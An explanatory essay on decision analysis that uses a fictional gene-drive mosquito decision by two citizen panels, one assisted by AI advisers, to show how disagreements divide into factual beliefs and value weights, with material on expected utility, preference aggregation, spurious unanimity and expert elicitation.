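# Splitting a disagreement between deliberating groups into differing factual beliefs and differing value weights

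## The question and the terms it needs

Two groups can deliberate on the same question and reach different conclusions because they expect different outcomes, because they care about the same outcomes to different degrees, or, often, for both reasons. Decision analysts, who help people lay out hard choices so that others can inspect the reasoning, have methods for recording a group's expectations separately from its priorities. An analyst can then use these records to try to work out how much of a disagreement comes from differing expectations and how much from differing priorities.

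### Two panels and one irreversible step

Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to release gene-drive mosquitoes now or wait five years while biologists run more trials in cages. A gene drive is a stretch of engineered DNA that spreads through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit it, instead of the usual half. This one would suppress the mosquito species that transmits malaria, but nobody could recall it after release.

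The ministry puts the question to two panels of citizens, whom it recruits in the same way. One panel has AI advisers, systems that answer its questions, look up studies and criticise its arguments. This is the assisted body. The unassisted body works on the same question without them. The assisted body recommends waiting and the unassisted body recommends release. (The case is fictional, and so are its numbers.)

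Waiting has irreversible consequences too, even though it looks cautious, because people die of malaria in the meantime. *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice*, a textbook chapter on conservation (Cook, Burgman and colleagues, 2022), mentions the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat whose decline people monitored without acting in time to save it.

What the ministry can usefully do with two contradictory recommendations depends on why the panels disagree. The assisted panel may think the drive will probably jump to other insects, while the unassisted panel thinks it probably won't. In that case, the ministry can ask geneticists about the jump and check what the AI advisers told the assisted panel about it. Or both panels may expect the same consequences, but the assisted panel minds the loss of insects more. More cage trials wouldn't resolve that disagreement. The ministry would have to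 decide whose priorities should count, and it might also wonder whether the advisers shifted the assisted panel's priorities.

That reasoning relies on the common claim that people can check a factual difference against evidence but not a difference in weights, so the two need different handling. The economist Friedman (1966) put it bluntly in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953. He judged that disinterested citizens in the West disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different consequences. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove such differences, whereas differences in basic values were ones "about which men can ultimately only fight".

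Friedman's example was the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted workers to have a living wage, but supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty by raising low pay, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work. He called his judgement that policy disagreements come mostly from differing predictions an empirical one that evidence could overturn. He also allowed that people who agreed on the economic consequences might still disagree about the political or social ones. And he admitted that economists weed out failed hypotheses slowly, so disagreements that evidence could resolve in principle may persist in practice.

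The philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar distinction in the 1940s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their wants cannot both be satisfied. Most real disputes involve both. A union and a company in a pay dispute want different things, and they may also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company earns. Their dispute continues as long as they want different things, even if they agree on every fact, and ends once they want the same thing, even if they still disagree about some facts. Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

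The claim has one premise about facts and another about weights, and the advice to handle factual and value disagreements differently depends on both. Testing the claim requires more exact terms than "facts" and "values".

### Options, criteria and weights

An option is a course of action that the decision-maker could take. Here the options are to release now or wait five years. A criterion is one kind of outcome that matters to the decision. The panels will use two criteria, which are malaria deaths averted and native insect species lost. A consequence table has a cell for each pair of option and criterion, and the cell gives the level that a body expects the option to reach on that criterion.

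| | Malaria deaths averted over ten years | Native insect species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20,000 | 2 |
| Wait five years | 10,000 | 0 |
| Worst level considered | 0 | 10 |
| Best level considered | 20,000 | 0 |

The entries for the two options are beliefs, which can be rough. Cook and colleagues advise giving each one a measure of its precision, such as an interval. The last two rows set the range of each criterion, which is the distance from the worst to the best level under consideration.

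The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for civil servants who compare options on several criteria, separates the roles of subject expert and stakeholder. The table comparing the options should use objective evidence where it exists and the judgement of subject experts where it does not. The people with a stake in the decision supply the preferences. One person may take both roles, but should not express preferences while acting as the expert.

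Preferences enter at two points. First, analysts convert each level into a value on a scale that usually runs from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best. The conversion need not follow a straight line. In the guide's example of a crisis call service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The shape of that curve is a value judgement, made before anyone compares one criterion with another. A straight line is enough for the mosquito example. Release scores 100 on deaths and 80 on species, and waiting scores 50 on deaths and 100 on species.

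Then come the value weights. A value weight is a number for how much a stated improvement on one criterion counts against stated improvements on the others, and analysts usually scale the weights to add up to 1. If a panel puts 0.5 on each criterion, it regards going from no deaths averted to 20,000 as worth exactly as much as going from ten species lost to none. Had the range for deaths stopped at 2,000, the same people with the same convictions ought to give that criterion a smaller weight. The guide warns against asking people simply how important a criterion sounds, because "safety" may then get a huge weight when the best and worst options hardly differ in safety. (Analysts have specific questions for drawing out weights properly.)

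The additive model combines all this in one line. The score of an option is the sum, over the criteria, of weight times performance, with performance on the 0–100 scale:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

With equal weights, release scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, and waiting scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75. A panel with the same table but weights of 0.2 on deaths and 0.8 on species would score release at 84 and waiting at 90, so it would wait. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. A score of 90 is not twice as good as 45, because zero is just the worst level somebody chose to consider.

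The model is valid only when the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. Suppose cost were also a criterion, and a panel would trade species for lives at one rate if the programme were cheap and at another if it were expensive. A simple weighted sum would then misrepresent the panel's preferences. According to the guide, a participant who keeps answering "it depends" is a practical warning sign of this problem.

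### Probability and expected utility

The table takes for granted that the drive stays in the target mosquito. Suppose it might spread to other insects, and that ten native species would then disappear. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a body believes that something will happen. A utility is a number for how much a body values an outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), slightly simplified:

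EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

With the equal-weight scores as utilities, release is worth 90 if the drive stays put and 50 if it spreads, and waiting is worth 75 either way. A body that puts the probability of spread at 0.1 gets 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 for release, so it recommends release. A body that puts it at 0.5 gets 70, so it recommends waiting. The recommendation changes from release to waiting when the probability of spread rises above 0.375. The two bodies have identical weights, so their disagreement comes entirely from their different beliefs about the probability of spread.

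### What else can divide the two bodies

People usually attribute disagreement between panels to differing beliefs about consequences or differing value weights. The panels could also disagree for several other reasons, some of which fit neither category.

| Source | How it could divide the panels | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | One panel thinks the drive can pass to related species through interbreeding, the other thinks the hybrids are sterile | Belief |
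| Forecasts | Both accept that interbreeding occurs, but one puts the probability of spread at 0.1 and the other at 0.5 | Belief |
| Value weights | One panel puts 0.5 on species, the other 0.8 | Value |
| Attitude to risk | One panel gives the worst case more influence than its probability alone would | Value, but distinct from the weights |
| Definitions | A species is "lost" for one panel when it leaves the country, for the other when it dies out everywhere | Neither |
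| Options considered | Only one panel thinks of a drive that fades out after a few generations | Neither |
| Criteria considered | One panel leaves out relations with neighbouring countries | Depends on the reason |
| Inconsistency | One panel would have answered differently a week later | Neither |

Beliefs about other people's values count as factual beliefs. A panel's prediction that farmers will be furious about the release, for example, can be wrong. Stevenson made the same point when he classified disagreement about attitudes as a kind of disagreement in belief.

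A disagreement about definitions is easy to mistake for one about facts. If the panels settle on one meaning of "lost" and then agree, their dispute was about the word, not about insects. If they still disagree, they at least know what the disagreement is about. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) counts either result as progress.

Attitude to risk is the hardest to classify. Cook and colleagues describe a choice between two river schemes. The best guess for the first is ten new pairs of lapwing, but it could produce as few as three. The second would more reliably produce six. Some people will prefer the second scheme. Expected utility theory attributes this preference to each extra pair adding less utility than the one before.

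But there seem to be two reasons for avoiding a gamble, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice illustrates with coffee. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys the first several cups equally, but would need a very large possible gain before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Both choose one cup for certain over a coin-flip between none and two, the first because of how they value coffee and the second because of their attitude to risk.

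The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the second reason its own term, a risk function r, which adjusts how much influence the better outcomes have. For an option with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the option's value under her rule is worse utility + r(p) × (better utility − worse utility). Suppose both panels agree that the probability of spread is 0.3, so p is 0.7. If one panel uses r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility and release scores 50 + 0.7 × 40 = 78, which is higher than the 75 for waiting. If the other uses r(p) = p², release scores 50 + 0.49 × 40 = 69.6, which is lower than 75. The panels then disagree about release even though they share every probability and every weight.

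Some defenders of expected utility would avoid the extra term by describing the outcomes more finely, so that a bad result after a gamble becomes "a bad result, plus regret at having gambled". Attitude to risk then becomes part of utility. It is not a belief about mosquitoes on either account, so it belongs on the value side, but an analyst who records only weights will miss it. The additive scores also leave it out, because value functions of this kind describe preferences under certainty, as the Government Analysis Function notes.

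Two groups with the same beliefs and values can still make different recommendations if they consider different options. In a worked example by Cook and colleagues, a group starts with seven schemes for managing a river and narrows them down to one that protects well against floods but does little for fish. Then a participant suggests adding meanders. The new version costs $5,000 more, gives the same flood protection and does far more for the fish, so the group adopts it. A second group with identical views that never thought of meanders would have recommended a different scheme.

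Leaving out a criterion has the same arithmetical effect as giving it a weight of zero. The omission may reflect the panel's values, if the panel truly does not care about the criterion, but Cook and colleagues list other reasons why people fail to disclose what matters to them: nobody asked, they did not expect any of the options to affect it, or they did not know how to express it. Not expecting any effect is a mistaken or at least unexamined belief, and the other two reasons are failures of procedure. People with an undisclosed concern may also put more weight on another criterion that correlates with it, which makes the recorded weights wrong as well.

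Inconsistency is probably a common source of disagreement between panels. The Government Analysis Function reports that when people directly rate how strongly they prefer one thing to another, their answers have limited repeatability, although their rankings repeat well. Two panels with the same beliefs and weights may therefore disagree because one applied them inconsistently. A gap of 0.1 between the panels' weights is also hard to interpret until someone has asked each panel for its weights twice.

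## Why conclusions alone do not show the source of a disagreement

The ministry generally cannot tell from the recommendations alone why the panels disagree, because many combinations of factual beliefs and value weights lead to the same recommendation. For the same reason, two panels that make the same recommendation may disagree about both the facts and the values.

### One recommendation, many explanations

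A choice reveals only the product of probability and utility. Suppose one body thinks a gain is 50% likely and values it at 4, while another thinks it is 25% likely and values it at 8. Both give the gain an expected value of 2, so both would trade a certain benefit they value at 1.9 for a chance at it, but not one they value at 2.1. An observer who sees only these choices cannot tell the two bodies apart.

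The mosquito example works the same way. Let w be a panel's weight on deaths averted, so that its weight on species is 1 − w, and let p be its probability that the drive spreads. Release then scores 100w + 80(1 − w)(1 − p), and waiting scores 50w + 100(1 − w). Release comes out ahead when

w / (1 − w) > 0.4 + 1.6p

A panel that gives deaths a weight of 0.6 recommends release even if it thinks the drive will probably spread, with p at 0.6. A panel that gives deaths a weight of only 0.2 recommends waiting even if it is certain that the drive will not spread. So a recommendation to wait could come from a panel that expects a disaster or from one that expects none. A recommendation shows the ministry only which side of the inequality the panel is on.

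### Why watching more choices may not help

An analyst could try to learn more by offering a panel member bets. Suppose she is indifferent between winning $100 if the drive spreads and winning $75 if it doesn't. If each dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, then 100p = 75(1 − p), and her probability of spread is about 43%.

But suppose she keeps bees, and the drive's spread would ruin her business. A dollar might then be worth three times as much to her if the drive spreads. In that case 3 × 100p = 75(1 − p), so her probability that it spreads is only 20%. She would accept and refuse the same bets under either explanation.

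Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which a person receives it. Once an analyst allows for this, a person's choices among bets are no longer enough to identify her beliefs. The analyst can replace her probabilities with any others that give every possible state some chance, rescale the utilities in each state to compensate, and still explain every choice she makes. This matters for public decisions because money, hospital beds and public trust are often worth more in bad states than in good ones.

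Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed a way around the problem in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*. They also use the person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with these. For example, the analyst could ask the beekeeper to imagine that the drive has a 50% chance of spreading. If she would then value $100 received if it spreads as much as $300 received if it doesn't, a dollar must be worth three times as much to her if the drive spreads. The analyst can combine that ratio with her real bets to get the 20%.

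*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (*Management Science*, 2000) points out that the method does not guarantee a unique probability, because the analyst picks the hypothetical distribution arbitrarily. A related set of axioms by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. A later generalisation of their result, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), uses two sets of preferences, one for ordinary options, whose results depend on the state, and one for lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. The two sets must agree within each state.

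All of these repairs need information beyond the person's choices among real options. She has to answer questions about situations in which the probabilities are not her own. Asking people directly for their beliefs and weights is another way to get the missing information.

### What if people also make mistakes?

So far we have assumed that the person chooses rationally, given her beliefs and utilities. If she might also reason badly, we can infer even less about them from her choices. Computer scientists encountered this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from their behaviour.

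Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour with two components. A reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. A planner, which includes all of the person's rationality and biases, turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

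Several absurd explanations therefore fit a panel's recommendation to wait. The panel may want nothing and recommend waiting regardless, it may value waiting for its own sake, or it may hate waiting but be so irrational that it always recommends the option it hates most.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour does not rule out these contrived ones. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The contrived explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a program for one needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart, about as simple, in which the person wants exactly the opposite and chooses the actions that serve those wants worst.

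They argue, though they do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones because they have to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of their behaviour would have to account for that difference. The results also depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

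People regularly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. A ministry that interprets a recommendation to wait as concern for insects relies on such assumptions. It is probably right to rely on them, but the recommendation itself cannot confirm them.

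*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) later tested how far data could replace assumptions. It used an easier setting, where the learner first sees people act in tasks whose rewards it already knows and uses those tasks to learn how they plan. Even there the problem was very difficult. Learning the biases helped a little, but it required a neural network as the model of planning, and the network's inaccuracy reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. An exact model of rationality did better, even though it was slightly wrong.

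*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a more hopeful result. The way people are irrational carries information about what they want, and an observer with the correct model of their irrationality can use it. For instance, if someone only panics when her children are in danger, her panic is good evidence that she cares about them. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the observer still has to get the correct model from somewhere. The paper also reports that wrongly assuming people are rational can produce worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping one's initial guess.

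### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

An agreement, like a disagreement, does not reveal its source. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates this with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, though either could back out. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal.

A man who thinks he will win the duel with probability p expects a payoff of p − 5(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. Both men want to fight, so each must think his chance of winning is greater than 5/6. They can't both be right, because their true chances add up to 1.

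Suppose two men each value winning a duel at 1, losing it at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each puts his own chance of winning at 90%. Each then expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning. Averaging their utilities gives (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whichever man wins, so the duel scores below no duel regardless of the averaged probability.

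The men disagree about who will win and about who should win, and the two disagreements cancel out to produce spurious agreement. If either man adopted the other's belief but kept his own utilities, he would expect a utility of 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4 and back out. He would also back out if he adopted the other's utilities but kept his own belief.

The economist Philippe Mongin called this pattern "spurious unanimity" in a 1997 working paper. The argument against counting such agreement is that unanimity normally supports a choice because everyone has a reason to want it, whereas here the reasons contradict each other. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. They compare it with an older example by Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, in which a decision-maker consults several experts about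 both probabilities and values. Every expert may prefer option a to option b, even though b does better when the experts' probabilities and utilities are each averaged. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

The same thing could happen to the ministry. Suppose that both panels had recommended release, with the following beliefs and weights:

| | Unassisted body | Assisted body | Average of the two |
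|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on deaths averted | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Weight on species lost | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Probability of spread | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Score for release | 84.4 | 69.2 | 72 |
| Score for waiting | 82.5 | 67.5 | 75 |

The unassisted body cares most about insects but thinks they are safe. The assisted body thinks the insects probably won't survive but cares most about malaria deaths. Both recommend release, although a body with the average of their beliefs and weights would recommend waiting. A ministry that saw only the recommendations would probably conclude that the AI advisers had made no difference.

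### Why pooling conflicts with unanimity

Averaging is one way of pooling, which means combining several people's beliefs and values into a single set for the group. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for pooling values in 1955. He assumed that individuals and society all maximise expected utility, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions.

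It would be natural to extend this to people who disagree about probabilities, by pooling their beliefs in one calculation and their utilities in another. But Hylland and Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, that this is impossible if society must also respect every unanimous preference and avoid having a dictator. (The requirement to respect unanimous preferences is the Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

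The conflict arises because society can respect the two men's unanimous wish to duel only if it counts one man's utilities more than five times as heavily as the other's. Suppose society gives a share a of the total weight to the first man's utilities and 1 − a to the second man's. Its utility is then 6a − 5 if the first man wins and 1 − 6a if the second man wins. No duel has a utility of zero, so society can prefer the duel only if at least one of these numbers is above zero, which requires a to be above 5/6 or below 1/6. If a is anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6, society has to overrule both men, whatever it believes about who will win.

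The theorems cover a much wider range of options than one duel, so their result is stronger. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) summarise it in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*: when people's values differ enough from one another, society can give everyone's values positive weight and still respect every unanimous preference only if they all have the same beliefs. Letting utilities depend on the state does not help much. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, allowed for this and still found that two expected-utility maximisers can reach a compromise that respects their shared preferences only under very restrictive conditions.

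Gilboa and colleagues found the impossibility of combining everyone's preferences troubling, partly because a ruling party might use it as an excuse to ignore the minority. They thought the unanimity requirement was at fault, and they weakened it.

Gilboa and colleagues' version applies only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If every individual is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. This rule doesn't cover the duel, because the men disagree about who will win. Gilboa and colleagues prove that society satisfies this weaker requirement exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. So society can pool probabilities and utilities separately once it no longer has to follow agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs.

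The theorem requires the weights on probabilities to add up to 1 but doesn't otherwise fix the weights. It therefore allows a dictator unless society adds further conditions. It also allows different weights for beliefs and for values, so the ministry could give geneticists more weight on the probability of spread while giving everyone equal weight on how much species matter.

### Which agreements should count?

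Restricting unanimity to cases of shared belief solves the mathematical problem, but it ignores many agreements that seem sound. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) looked for a rule that would exclude fewer of them, and they contrast two deals. In one, Alice likes apples, Bob likes bananas, and they trade fruit. Both are better off, and neither has made a mistake. In the other, Ann and Bill have a dollar each and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3, so both expect to turn their dollar into about $1.33, although at least one of them must be wrong.

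Under their rule, an agreement counts if a single belief would lead every party to the same preference. The fruit trade counts because it involves no uncertainty. The oil bet does not count because Ann gains only if the probability is above one half and Bill gains only if it is below.

A third deal shows that the parties need not share a belief. Agnes has an idea for a start-up that would net $10 million if it succeeded and lose her $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up the $1 million for half of the profit. Both would want the deal whether the chance was 90% or 30%, so their disagreement plays no part in it.

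This rule is practical because an outsider who knows what the parties value can apply it without knowing what they believe. It is also cautious by design, in that it rejects an agreement only when no shared belief could support it. Some economists would also require the supporting belief to lie between the parties' actual beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reply that once we admit that each party may be wrong, it is hard to rule out that they are all wrong in the same direction.

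Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose a "belief-proof" rule, which counts only agreements that hold under every belief society could consider reasonable. They prove that this rule is equivalent to pooling beliefs and values separately. Kurata and Nakamura describe the idea as an imaginary exchange of beliefs, in which each person checks whether she would still agree using the others' probabilities.

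The rules give different answers for the duel, the start-up and the two panels that both recommend release:

| Rule | Duel | Start-up | Both panels recommend release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unanimity | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Only options with agreed probabilities | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| No-betting | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Belief-proof | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

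The panels pass the no-betting test because both would recommend release if they put the probability of spread at 0.05. They fail the belief-proof test because the unassisted panel would recommend waiting if it adopted the assisted panel's probability of 0.85. The belief-proof test seems more useful to the ministry, which doesn't know which panel is right about the drive and so should care whether the agreement would survive whichever one is right.

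### Agreeing not to judge

Panels often decline to rank two options because they are too unsure of the probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura ask whether society should decline to judge X at least as good as Y when no individual makes that judgment. In their model, each person has a range of plausible probabilities and judges one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well across the whole range.

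In a hypothetical example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are comparing a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. The reform has two possible outcomes. The first gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and the second gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the probability of the first outcome is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. At 0.2, Bob expects 10, so he won't say it either.

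The reform gives Ann and Bob an average of −20 whatever happens, so a society that weighs them equally should clearly prefer the status quo. Under the rule, however, society shouldn't state that preference. Ann and Bob's agreement is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs, because each relies on a different part of it.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem is general. When people's values differ enough, a society that follows the rule can give weight to several people's values only if those people share one precise probability. If they share a range of probabilities instead, it must use one person's values alone. Applying the rule only where people agree on the value of the relevant outcomes fixes this. Society may then use a weighted sum of people's values, but its own range of probabilities must be wide enough. For every way of picking one plausible probability from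 each person, that range must include some weighted average of the picks.

Even if both panels told the ministry that they could not call waiting the safer choice, and gave the same range for the probability of spread, the ministry couldn't assume that they agreed. One panel might think the probability is near the low end of the range and the other near the high end.

### Voting on reasons or on recommendations

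A similar conflict can arise when members of a single panel vote. Suppose a panel of three agrees that the ministry should release the mosquitoes only if the drive will stay in the target species and the extra malaria deaths averted are worth the loss of two native species.

| | The drive will stay put | The lives are worth the species | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
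| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel recommends waiting if its members vote directly on the recommendation, but releasing if they vote on each claim and then draw the conclusion from those votes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem in the early 2000s and proved that no voting procedure can accept every mix of consistent individual opinions, treat all members and all claims alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group opinions.

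Voting on claims can even overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose release also required a third claim, that mosquitoes will not quickly evolve resistance to the drive. If only Member A rejected it, all three members would want to wait, because each rejects a different claim. But every claim would pass by two votes to one, so the panel would have to recommend release.

Voting on the recommendation avoids imposing a conclusion that most members reject, but the panel may be unable to give consistent reasons for its recommendation. Voting on the claims produces a recommendation with reasons and keeps the factual claim separate from the value claim. However, the result can depend on how someone divides the question into claims, and members who care mainly about the outcome have a motive to misreport their views on those claims.

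The ministry should also make sure that both panels use the same voting method. Otherwise, panels whose members held identical opinions could make opposite recommendations, and the ministry might blame the AI advisers for a difference caused by the voting method.

### What happens when the evidence arrives

A spurious agreement can collapse when the panels learn something new, even though it may look harmless while both get the recommendation they want. For example, the two panels that recommended release might both conclude from new cage trials that the probability of spread is 0.3. The unassisted panel's score for release would then fall from 84.4 to 71.4, below its 82.5 for waiting, so it would change its recommendation. The assisted panel's score for release would rise from 69.2 to 84.6, so it would become more confident in its recommendation.

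Settling their factual disagreement has led the panels to disagree about what to do. Their weights had always differed, but the ministry could have discovered this earlier only by asking both panels for their probabilities and weights while they still agreed on what to do.

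## Eliciting beliefs and value weights separately

The ministry must ask each panel about its probabilities and its weights in separate questions. Decision analysts usually ask these questions late in the process, after a group has agreed on what it is deciding and which outcomes could matter.

### From a vague problem to a table

Gregory, Failing and colleagues, in *Structured Decision Making*, a 2012 handbook on environmental choices, divide the procedure into six steps. A typical group has 10 to 20 people, who meet three to eight times. In the mosquito case, the work could look like this:

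| Step | What the group produces | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the decision | Release now or wait five years | The ministry, with a facilitator |
| Define objectives and measures | Malaria deaths averted over ten years, native insect species lost | The panel |
| Develop options | Release, wait, perhaps a drive that fades out | The panel, with advice from experts |
| Estimate consequences | Figures for each option, and a probability of spread | Scientists and people with local knowledge |
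| Weigh trade-offs and choose | How much the species count against the lives | The panel, though the ministry keeps the final decision |
| Implement, monitor and review | Insect counts after the decision | The ministry's staff |

When the panel sets objectives, it lists what matters but doesn't yet state how much each item matters. Cook and colleagues recommend asking of each item, "why is that important?" A panel member who wants fewer mosquitoes presumably wants them because mosquitoes carry malaria, which would make "fewer mosquitoes" a means and "fewer malaria deaths" the objective. A table with a row for each would count the same benefit twice.

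Gregory and colleagues illustrate the later steps with a traveller choosing among three flights from Vancouver to New York. The first costs $2,000 and takes 6 hours, the second costs $1,200 and takes 5, and the third costs $600 and takes 10 to 12. She also cares about comfort, but the comfort ratings are too uncertain to separate the flights. The second flight is cheaper and quicker than the first, so she can drop the first without deciding how much she values time or money. She then has to decide whether avoiding five to seven hours of travel is worth $600. Airline records could correct her estimate of the hours, but she would still have to judge how much her time is worth.

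Gregory and colleagues think a good table and a structured discussion, without formal weights, are enough for a large share of environmental decisions. That is reasonable advice for a group that only has to choose, but the ministry has to explain why two groups chose differently, and a panel that reaches its choice through discussion alone leaves no record of its weights.

A common shortcut is to have panel members rate every option from 0 to 100 on every criterion. Suppose a member gives release 30 for its effect on insects. She might give that score because she expects release to wipe out seven species, or because she expects it to wipe out two and finds that appalling. The Government Analysis Function allows direct ratings in light-touch work, but points out that they conflate how well an option performs with how much people want that performance. Under the separate procedure, an entomologist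 estimates that two species will disappear, and the panel member then decides how bad that would be.

The entomologist can't determine from her expertise how many species are worth a human life. If she rated the options directly, the table would reflect her view on that question as well as her knowledge of insects.

### Asking for probabilities and ranges

People who know a subject well can still be bad at expressing their knowledge in numbers. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision*, describe several ways experts go wrong. An expert may judge how easily she can imagine an event instead of how likely it is. She may fix on an initial number and adjust it too little. She may overestimate the chance of a result she hopes for, even if she has no formal conflict of interest.

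For a quantity such as deaths averted, an analyst can divide the possible values into bands, such as 0 to 5,000 and 5,000 to 10,000, and ask the expert how likely each band is. Alternatively, the analyst can fix the probabilities and ask for the values, for example the figure that the expert is 95% sure the true number will exceed. Either method gives a probability distribution, which shows both what the expert expects and how unsure she is.

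IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is one of several protocols for eliciting beliefs from more than one expert. Each expert first gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* presents this format as a way to reduce overconfidence. A facilitator then shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss them. Afterward, each expert privately gives a second estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates with a formula, so the experts do not have to agree.

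Suppose three entomologists first estimate the probability of spread at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. In the discussion, the third realises that she had counted hybrids that cannot reproduce. She lowers her estimate to 0.5, the others keep theirs, and the average falls to 0.3. This is below the 0.375 threshold for a panel with equal weights, so the discussion changes the panel's recommendation from waiting to release.

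The SHELF (Sheffield elicitation framework) protocol also starts with private estimates but aims for a single distribution that the group accepts. If the experts don't converge by themselves, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. The Delphi method replaces the discussion with rounds of feedback, in which the experts see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They have no other contact with each other.

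IDEA's private second estimates have an advantage for the ministry over a consensus figure, because they show whether the experts still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. A consensus figure of 0.3 could come from three experts who all believe it, or from a compromise between one who believes 0.1 and another who believes 0.5.

Expert judgements can also be tested. An expert is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. In Cooke's classical method, the experts answer extra "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or can find out. Soares and colleagues describe a project in which experts projected how common resistance to particular antibiotics would become. Its ten seed questions were about resistance rates in earlier periods, for which data existed.

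Suppose an expert gives a 90% range for each of ten such quantities. If she is well calibrated and the questions are independent, eight or fewer of her ranges will contain the true value about a quarter of the time, so a score of eight would be no cause for concern. A score of five or fewer would occur only about once in 600 such tests, so it would be strong evidence that her ranges are too narrow.

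An expert who answered every question about a percentage with "between 0 and 100" would never be wrong, but her answers would provide no information. Cooke's method therefore scores informativeness as well as accuracy, and gives more influence to experts who do well on both.

This weighting can change a recommendation. If the third entomologist did much better on the seed questions than her colleagues, the analyst might weight her estimate at 70% and theirs at 20% and 10%. If her final estimate was 0.5 and theirs were 0.3 and 0.1, the combined probability of spread would be 0.42 instead of 0.3, and the panel would again recommend waiting. Two panels could therefore hear the same experts, hold the same values and still disagree because they combined the experts' answers differently.

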